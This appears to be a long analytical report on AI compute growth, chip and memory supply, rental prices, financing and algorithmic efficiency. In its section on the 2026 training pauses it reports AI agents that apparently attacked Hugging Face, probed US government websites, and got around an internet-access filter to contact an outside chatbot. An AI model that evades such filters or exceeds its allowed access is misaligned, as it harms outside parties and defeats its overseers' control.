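Chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Buyers need time to install chips, and if that took three months, about 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation. The table compares this total with Epoch AI's estimates for five leading laboratories, including SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
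|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | – | 38% |

Epoch AI concludes that the five laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, but this depends on how long chips take to install. If installation took six months, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were running, and the same estimates would put the laboratories' share at 51%.

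Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but their laboratories do not get all of it. Google rents out chips to cloud customers, and Meta uses many of its own to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Much of the remaining compute goes to smaller developers, companies that run open models, and researchers who train models for images, sound or biology.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their share of the world's compute. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world total tripled. In an example from Epoch AI, two laboratories start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and growth continues at those rates. Their share rises by a third each year, so it doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% in five. After that, they could grow hardly any faster than the world total.

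A laboratory can therefore gain computing power without adding to the world's total, by renting another laboratory's chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

### Capacity for agents

H100-equivalents compare chips by how many 8-bit operations they can do per second, but this is a poor guide to how well they run agents. An agent may have read a whole code base before it takes its next step. To avoid processing all that text again, the chip keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in memory and reads them each time it generates a new token, so the size and speed of the memory can limit how many agents a chip can serve.

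Inference performance can improve much more than raw speed, so Epoch AI built an Inference Performance Index to measure it, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief*. The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each has a stored context of 262,000 tokens and about 1,000 new tokens to process, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

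Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity of all the AI chips sold, measured by the index, rose 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2x to 5.1x) between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Capacity in 8-bit operations rose 2.6-fold over the same period. Nvidia's Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. They supplied half of the world's 8-bit capacity in mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity for agents. By the index, a GB300 can do eight times as much agent work as an H200, a chip from the previous generation.

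The index predicts what hardware could do with good software, and real systems may fall well short. When Epoch AI tested the prediction with the open model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the expected throughput. If every chip fell short by half, the growth rate would be unchanged. But if software makes better use of older chips than of newer ones, as is common soon after a new generation appears, actual capacity grew less than 4.6-fold.

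The growth rate is also likely to fall. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the total grew 4.6-fold. The total cannot keep growing faster than the additions to it, so its growth will slow towards 3.3-fold or less unless sales accelerate. The next generation of chips is unlikely to bring another eightfold jump. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Vera Rubin to offer about 2.2 times the agentic capacity of a GB300.

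### The closest equivalent to OpenAI's Law today

| Measure | What it counts | Growth per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations in one final run | 4x–5x, up to about 2025 | No known estimates for closed frontier models of 2026 |
| Power | Electricity for a company's computing equipment | 3.1x, OpenAI, 2023–2025 | Misses gains in efficiency |
| Compute spending | Money paid for compute | 3x for OpenAI, 4x for Anthropic | Prices change |
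| H100-equivalents used | Peak 8-bit speed of the chips a company uses | 4.1x, OpenAI, 2023–2025 | Requires assumptions about the mix of chips |
| Agentic inference capacity | Requests that all chips sold could serve at once | 4.6x, 2025–2026 | Measures potential, for one workload |

The number of H100-equivalents a laboratory uses is the best candidate to replace OpenAI's original measure. It also combines the speed of chips with the number a developer chooses to use, but it includes experiments and inference. Agentic inference capacity is less suitable because it measures what the world's hardware could do, regardless of who owns it or whether it is switched on. It is closer to a wider version of Huang's Law.

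On this measure, OpenAI's compute doubled about every six months from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, compared with every 3.4 months in the original trend. Calling this a law would be premature because the series has only three points, all from one company, and growth over these two years may not predict much about growth over the next two.

The points also depend on what OpenAI chose to disclose. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (taekim) reports that OpenAI has used its capacity as a selling point, telling investors that it has a large advantage in compute over Anthropic. The 1.4-gigawatt figure for Anthropic comes from an OpenAI memo to investors, so the main evidence about Anthropic comes from a competitor. It implies that Anthropic had 74% as much power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, although Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was only 42%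 as large. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips, but the memo may also be wrong.

Both companies rent nearly all their chips, so it is unclear which to count. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which OpenAI neither pays for nor controls. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%. Anthropic pays for the compute when Amazon or Google serves its models to customers, so Epoch AI includes it. Similar work is therefore counted in Anthropic's total but not in OpenAI's.

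Plans are another source of error. Companies announce them more readily than results, but putting them on the same line as past use would mix an observed trend with targets. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 and to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, its power capacity would grow 2.5x a year, which is slower than before. Investment by the large cloud companies is also a poor measure of present use, because some of the money pays for leases and power contracts for future data centres, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out.

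Even accurate capacity figures would not show how much of that capacity was used. The direct successor to the 2018 measure would be the number of operations a laboratory completes in a year, broken down into final training runs, experiments and inference. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they allocate their compute, which would provide part of this, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

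## What limits compute use in 2026: chips, memory, power, money and restraint

Rental prices help to show whether AI developers use as much compute as they want or only as much as they can get. If the price of compute and the amount sold both rise, demand must have grown, because buyers would otherwise have bought less at the higher price. If the price falls while the amount sold rises, supply must have grown, because sellers would not otherwise have offered more for less. When supply and demand have both grown, the direction of the price shows which grew more, but not by how much.

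The test requires the price of a product that stays the same from year to year. An hour on one Nvidia H100 always provides about the same amount of compute, so its rental price is a fair measure. That price should normally fall as faster chips begin to compete with the H100.

### Rents from 2024 to 2026

The supply of AI compute outpaced demand for most of 2025. Crosley (2025) reports in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* that one index of H100 rental prices fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, and that more than 300 companies now rent out GPUs. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025.

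The hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract then rose almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Most people in the market had expected rents to drop as Blackwell chips arrived. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, and some were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier.

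In the autumn, rents were still 35% higher than in January for the H100, 120% higher for the newer B200 and 160% higher for the H200, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so its much larger rise may reflect demand for running agents, which depends heavily on memory.

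The direction of GPU rents is more certain than their level. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour for mid-October, compared with $2.74 in actual transactions.

| Date | Rent per H100-hour | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $3.06 | Silicon Data index | Crosley |
| June 2025 | $2.36 | Silicon Data index | Crosley |
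| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Actual transactions | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | $3.53 | Advertised rates | EconoTimes |

Prices rose 50% from the June 2025 index to October's advertised rate, but only 16% to October's transaction price. SemiAnalysis also sells price data and arranges rentals, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so both gain from confidence in the market. But their figures fit together reasonably well. SemiAnalysis reported that one-year contracts passed $2 in late January, and a 35% rise from there would give $2.70, close to October's transaction price.

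The world's computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Prices rose too, so demand must have grown faster than supply.

### Memory prices and Nvidia's margin

Rents rose partly because memory became much more expensive. According to Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, the price of one common type of memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. SemiAnalysis put contract prices for two types in early 2026 at four and five times their level a year earlier. AI server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, which led some cloud operators to delay or abandon new clusters that would have added to the supply of GPUs for rent.

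Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports that Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of its products, rose only slightly, from 73.4% in the quarter ending in October 2025 to 74.8% a year later. Quarterly revenue doubled over the same period, from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion.

Nvidia would probably have raised its margin further if it had charged whatever the shortage allowed. Its prices can still rise while its margin stays flat, because if the parts for a GPU cost 20% more, Nvidia must charge 20% more to keep its margin at 75%. It seems to have passed on the higher cost of memory without taking much extra for itself, which left most of the gains from the shortage to memory makers and companies that already owned GPUs.

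AI companies also ration compute without raising prices, which a test based on prices would miss. In April 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand and that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Usage limits alone are weak evidence of a shortage. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* points out that someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider about ten times as much, while a monthly subscription brings in the same $20. A company with flat-rate subscriptions would therefore limit heavy users even if it had chips to spare, but flat-rate pricing does not explain outages as easily.

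### How fast the world's supply is growing

In *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (January 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the total computing capacity of AI chips had grown about 3.3x a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7x to 4.1x), doubling every seven months. In October it found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

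The January and October figures differ mainly in the period they cover. The January trend includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, while the October trend starts after this surge. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100s and H200s in the first quarter of 2023 and 422,000 in the last. The January figure also counts all the chips sold so far, and the October figure only those sold in one quarter. This matters less because, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Epoch AI fitted the January trend to quarterly sales as well.

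A stock also takes time to reflect slower growth in the flow. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly three times as many as a year earlier, so they sold about 13 million in 2025. If sales grow 2.5x a year and nobody retires any chips, the total develops like this:

| Year | Sold in the year, millions | Total at year's end, millions | Growth of the total |
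|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0x |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7x |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6x |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 2.5x |

Rising spending and better hardware would together roughly explain growth of 2.5x a year. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. If each dollar buys 1.5 times as much performance every year, new capacity grows 1.7 × 1.5, or about 2.55x. Bigger budgets would then account for 57% of the doublings and better hardware for 43%. Epoch AI used a more cautious 1.3x for hardware in this calculation, which gives about 2.2x.

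Epoch AI saw signs that growth had slowed further by mid-2026, but the evidence was not statistically significant and might only have reflected a lull between chip generations. Later figures support that explanation. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin by the end of July, but the Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion in the following quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, doubled its shipments of them in one quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents.

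### How long a developer can outgrow the world

A developer whose compute grows faster than the world's eventually runs out of chips to rent. If its compute grows 4x a year and world capacity grows 2.5x, its share rises 1.6x a year, and the time until it needs everything is:

years = ln(1 ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 2.5)

For a developer that starts with 5% of world capacity, this is ln(20) ÷ ln(1.6), or about 6.4 years. The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates.

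| Starting share | Roughly the position of | World capacity grows 2.5x a year | World capacity grows 3.3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A hypothetical developer | 6.4 years | 15.6 years |
| 11% | OpenAI, end of 2025 | 4.7 years | 11.5 years |
| 38% | Five leading laboratories, end of 2025 | 2.1 years | 5.0 years |

In practice the limit comes sooner, because no developer could rent every chip on Earth. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and these companies need much of it themselves. The last row also assumes that all five laboratories grow 4x a year, which may be too fast for some of them. Still, the group as a whole could hardly keep growing 4x a year beyond 2027 unless world capacity grew faster than 2.5x a year.

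A single training run has more room to grow than its developer's total compute, because it uses only a small part of that total. A laboratory could keep increasing the size of its largest run for some years after its total compute stopped growing faster than the world's, by diverting chips from experiments or from serving customers.

### Chips, packaging and memory

AI chip manufacturers combine a processor die with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base. This step, called advanced packaging, needs its own specialised factories. A shortage of dies, memory or packaging limits the number of finished chips, even if the other two are plentiful. SemiAnalysis found in 2026 that memory supply was tight, as was capacity for making 3 nm processors at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips.

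Nvidia has responded by ordering years ahead. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, Tom's Hardware reports, and the latest increase came mainly from multiyear deals for memory. Hardwareluxx adds that Nvidia agreed to spend almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and billions more with another, SPIL. A third supplier, Kinsus, is to increase the capacity it reserves for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. (Kinsus makes substrates, the boards on which packaged chips sit.)

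Nvidia's supply commitments give some idea of how much growth it expects. In the three months to October, its products cost it $29 billion, about a quarter of its revenue. That is a rate of $117 billion a year. For the financial year that ends in January 2028, it has already committed to $203 billion of supplies, 1.7 times that rate, and it can still add more. Some of the increase will go on more expensive memory instead of more chips, so the number of chips may grow by less.

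Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, thinks memory will be the tightest constraint. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute* summarises his view as an "enormous incoming memory crunch" that will matter more than shortages of processor dies or power. The jump in memory prices is consistent with this, as is Nvidia's decision to put most of its latest commitments into memory, since a buyer has little reason to sign for several years if it can easily get what it needs next quarter.

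### Power, sites and construction time

By January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That is a small amount compared with the roughly 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity in the United States alone. The difficulty is delivering hundreds of megawatts to a single site by a set date.

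So far, power has not stopped the largest AI data centres from growing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3x a year. Computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster, about 3.3x a year, which implies that the compute per watt of the chips at record sites has risen about 1.4x a year. Epoch AI counts 80,000 H100-equivalents at the largest site in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025.

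Patel says that "scaling power in the US will not be a problem", because gas turbines, restarted nuclear plants and grid upgrades can add 20 gigawatts a year. Alderson, an independent blogger, however, blames most data centre delays on shortages of power, chips, memory and construction workers, and argues that spending more will not get a data centre finished until those become available.

Anthropic's expansion suggests that sites already connected to the grid are scarce even if electricity is not. Its partner Fluidstack is leasing five data centres from or with several developers instead of building one large campus. Epoch AI explains that an empty field is no substitute for a site with a large power connection, finished grid work and permits. By using developers who already hold such sites, Anthropic can build in several places at once instead of waiting for one company to acquire and connect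 them all.

Lead times vary greatly between parts of the system. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install delivered hardware in early 2025, and weeks by the end of that year. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, while recent power stations of more than 3 gigawatts took about five years. A developer that suddenly wants more compute therefore has to wait or outbid others for existing chips.

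### Money, and the risk of buying early

Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies would begin to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace.

Epoch AI examined Anthropic's financing to test whether money was already the limit. Lenders have lent nearly $50 billion for the building plan Anthropic announced in November 2025. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A separate company borrows this money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for 1.43 gigawatts of data centre capacity.

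Suppliers made the loans safer for lenders. Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Most of the debt that Broadcom supports pays 5.75% interest, while another $4.5 billion lent without its support pays 8.5%. Broadcom's promise explains only part of that difference, because the supported lenders are also first in line for repayment.

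Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading laboratories, but an article in The Information argues that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Anthropic's deals come close to that, at roughly $35 billion a gigawatt for chips and $11 billion for buildings.

Both views may be right about different borrowers. The Information's article introduces a discussion with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which are much smaller than Google and rely heavily on debt. Asianet Newsable reports that shares in CoreWeave and Nebius were among those that fell the most when investors began to doubt such companies in autumn 2026. Around the same time, SpaceX secured $40 billion of debt to buy GPUs and expand its data centres.

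The laboratories' commitments also run well ahead of their income. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, although its annualised revenue had only passed $25 billion by February. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO reveals the compute gamble that could sink any AI company* (2026), Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, says that ordering compute one or two years in advance is difficult because "really small movements in monthly or weekly growth rates" compound into very different outcomes. If demand grows 10% a month, a company needs about 10 times as much compute after two years, while at 12% it needs 15 times as much. A company that orders for 12% growth and gets 10% has about 35% of its ordered capacity idle, while one that orders for 10% has to turn away a third of its potential business if demand grows at 12%.

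Money becomes a harder limit if present growth continues. Capital spending that rises 70% a year from $1 trillion in 2026 would reach $4.9 trillion in 2029, about 15% of today's US GDP. If the leading laboratories had by then absorbed most of the world's chips and still wanted to quadruple their compute each year, their budgets would have to rise about 2.7x a year, even if chips gave 1.5 times as much performance per dollar each year. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

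### Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by 2030, assuming developers were willing to pay for it.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus of 1–5 gigawatts | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US regions, 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
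| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Latency is the unavoidable delay as a calculation passes through a network's layers and between chips. Adding chips does not shorten it, so it limits how much training can be done in a given time. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips.

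Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 GPUs needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, 8-bit training to double efficiency and runs to last 3 times as long, which together reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

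Training compute was on course, as far as anyone outside the laboratories can tell. If it grew 4x a year from the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4 in July 2025, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029. The study's assumption that training runs would become three times as long looks less safe, given the limits on training time.

One planned site would reach the study's power range for 2030 several years early. SpaceXAI plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which would take roughly 1.2 gigawatts if all the chips were GB200s. If the record for power at a single site kept doubling every ten months from there, it would reach 6 gigawatts about two years later.

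Chip supply is also growing fast enough, in theory. The study's central estimate was that a developer could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to training by 2030. If sales grow 2.5x a year, that would be less than an eighth of the world's total of about 870 million at the end of 2029. But reaching that total would require the trillions of dollars in annual spending described above.

The order of the limits has so far differed from the one Epoch AI expected for 2030. In 2026 the clearest signs of shortage are in memory and chips, while developers of record-size sites are still finding power. Epoch AI did note that packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the main constraints on chip production in 2024, and memory still is one. Power could still become the tighter limit as sites grow from one gigawatt to several.

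### The training pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back some training for safety reasons, although they had the hardware to run it. In July OpenAI had found that a group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

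Anthropic's pause was narrower. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. It also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September. An agent in a training run had got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. It seems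 not to have announced a restart by early October.

These pauses reduced the companies' demand for training compute for a few weeks, while the number of chips stayed the same. The effect on the long-term trend depends on how long a pause lasts. If a developer's training compute grows 4x a year, a two-week delay leaves it about 5% below its previous path, and a six-month delay would leave it 50% below.

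The pauses had no visible effect on chip sales. They fell within Nvidia's quarter from late July to 25 October, when its data-centre revenue rose 110% from a year earlier to $107.6 billion. Customers had ordered most of those chips long before, so a lasting change in their plans would take time to affect sales. A company that pauses training can also use its chips to serve customers, although OpenAI's September pause covered some of that work too.

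### Willingness to pay against physical supply

The main evidence that physical supply limits compute use comes from the rental market. In early 2026, companies with money could not find GPUs to rent, and rents for old chips rose when they should have fallen. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. If this is right, developers would use considerably more compute at today's prices with a larger supply.

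The opposing case is that supply follows money after a delay. Companies build memory factories, packaging lines and power stations only when they expect buyers, and Nvidia's suppliers can judge how much to build from its $390 billion of commitments. The previous shortage ended this way. GPUs were scarce in 2023 and 2024, but chip makers greatly increased their sales, and by 2025 rental prices were falling. On this view, compute is short today mostly because buyers expected to need less when they placed their orders a year or two ago. Anthropic's annualised revenue then more than tripled in a single quarter, faster than anyone could have built capacity to match.

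Physical supply looks like a tighter limit than willingness to pay for 2026 and probably 2027, because hardware for those years depends largely on factories and sites that already exist or are under construction. Willingness to pay matters more in later years, but how soon it becomes the tighter limit depends on memory, where prices have risen most. If memory makers can expand as quickly as chip makers did in 2023, rental prices should start to fall again while capacity keeps growing. Otherwise, developers could spend much more and get only a little more compute.

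## How much AI progress depends on compute: the dispute from 2018 to 2026

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post for AI Impacts last revised in February 2019, Garfinkel concluded from OpenAI's trend that each unit of compute had produced less progress than people had realised, because AI systems had needed more compute than people had thought to reach their 2018 abilities. Garfinkel added that such fast growth in compute was less sustainable than slower growth would have been. If compute was a main driver of progress, as OpenAI supposed, progress would probably slow down soon, and AI would be less advanced by then than people had hoped.

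Garfinkel thought this should be the default interpretation, because people in other fields treat fast-growing inputs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, have spent exponentially more on research without developing new drugs any faster.

Garfinkel also described what a more hopeful argument would need. Its supporters would have to estimate the least compute that could match the human brain, using evidence unrelated to recent returns on compute. They would also have to show that this amount would become available before growth hit its limits, and that having it would be nearly enough to train systems that could do much of what people do. He doubted that anyone could make all of this convincing.

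*On AI and Compute* expressed the disagreement as a formula, capability = compute × algorithms. If compute turns out to be higher than expected, either algorithms are worse than people thought or capability is higher. Garfinkel concluded that algorithms were worse. The essay replied that nobody could measure capability precisely, so part of the explanation could be that capability was higher. Garfinkel's argument therefore matters most to people who forecast AI by extrapolating from recent results without knowing how fast compute was growing, and less to those who expect powerful AI once compute passes some threshold.

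### The argument after eight years

Garfinkel was right that compute could not keep growing at that rate, but progress did not stall when the growth slowed, at least for language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 1,324 test results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. It gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, set so that a model should get about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

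Whether this counts as diminishing returns depends on how progress is measured. The best models' scores rose linearly while training compute grew exponentially, so each equal gain in score took several times as much compute as the one before. But the scores also predict a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. A gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a time horizon 7.6 times as long. A steady rise in scores is therefore exponential growth in time horizon, and the choice between the two measures depends on how much more a system is worth when it can do longer tasks.

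The evidence for the threshold argument is mixed. *On AI and Compute* assumed that the brain performs about 10^16 operations a second, so 18 years of human thought would take roughly 10^25 FLOP. In March 2019, it expected a project of that size within five years, even if compute growth slowed. GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, reached that level after four. Grok 4 later passed the equivalent of 300 years, the essay's other milestone for human-level learning. AI projects therefore reached these milestones about when the optimists had hoped, if their low estimate for the brain was right. But the essay also expected that developers would then still need better algorithms, so passing the milestones did not show that compute was nearly enough.

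### Separating algorithms from compute

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by the least training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If developers use four times as much compute and their methods are three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold.

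In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) set out to measure algorithmic progress alone, because hardware trends were already well understood. They rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images had fallen 44-fold in seven years, which means efficiency had doubled every 16 months, faster than Moore's Law.

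Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the share of progress credited to algorithms depends on the performance level chosen. Early models can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so better algorithms seem to contribute little. For a hard target, an early model might need almost unlimited compute, so algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* avoided rebuilding old models by fitting a formula to hundreds of published results from 2012 to 2023. It took the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters N and training tokens D with effective quantities that grow over time:

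effective model size = N × e^(g × years)

effective data = D × e^(h × years)

The fitted values of g and h measure how much larger an older model would have to be, and how much more data it would need, to match a newer one. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold reduction over the whole period. Raw compute grew about ten million-fold, so better algorithms accounted for nearly two-fifths of the doublings in effective compute.

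This method counts any improvement that model size and data quantity do not explain as algorithmic progress, even if it came from better data. It also assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any given time. But the developers with the most compute may also have the best techniques, and a critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true yearly rate of algorithmic progress might be as much as nine times lower. Ho, who co-wrote the study, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

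Estimates from late 2025 are much higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues put the gain at roughly 6x a year using their combined capability scores, but their results ranged from about 2x to 400x. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracked the least training compute that any model had needed so far to reach each score on an index of AI capability. That minimum typically fell 16-fold a year, or 60-fold in an average weighted by the author's judgement of each level. The author expected about 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

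| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7x |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on text | 2012–2023 | 2.8x |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | To 2025 | About 6x |
| MIRI | Index score, for the cheapest model to reach it | 2023–2025 | 16x–60x |

The MIRI figure is so high partly because matching an existing level of capability is easier than reaching it first. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capability and took 3% as much compute to train. Catch-up gains of this kind depend on the compute another developer used to train the larger model, and a developer aiming for a new level of capability has no better model to copy.

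Developers can also tune models to the benchmarks, which makes recent models look more efficient than they are. Ho's best guess in 2026 was 10x a year for all training, including the stages after pre-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

If efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Ho found this hard to believe, since the two models look fairly similar. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested individual innovations to find out where such gains come from.

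They started with a small modern transformer and reversed its improvements one at a time, such as how it encodes word order or adjusts its parameters. Most of the improvements had raised efficiency less than twofold. Together, all the tested changes since the LSTM, the main design for language models before the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Generous allowances for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parameters at a time brought the total to about 76 times, nearly 300 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain.

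They then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove, they found:

transformer loss ∝ compute^−0.093

LSTM loss ∝ compute^−0.067

Because the exponents differ, the transformer's advantage grows with scale. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. The ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute therefore grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, this ratio rose from 7.9 at a high loss to 29 at a lower one.

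Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They also calculated how much developers gained by switching from Kaplan and colleagues' split between model size and data to the Chinchilla split.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan split to Chinchilla split | 3.7x | 16% |
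| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6x | 12% |
| All | about 3,360x | 100% |

On this account, 88% of the gain came from two changes whose full benefit requires a lot of compute. A developer limited to 10^16 FLOP would have gained about 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's Law provides in ten years.

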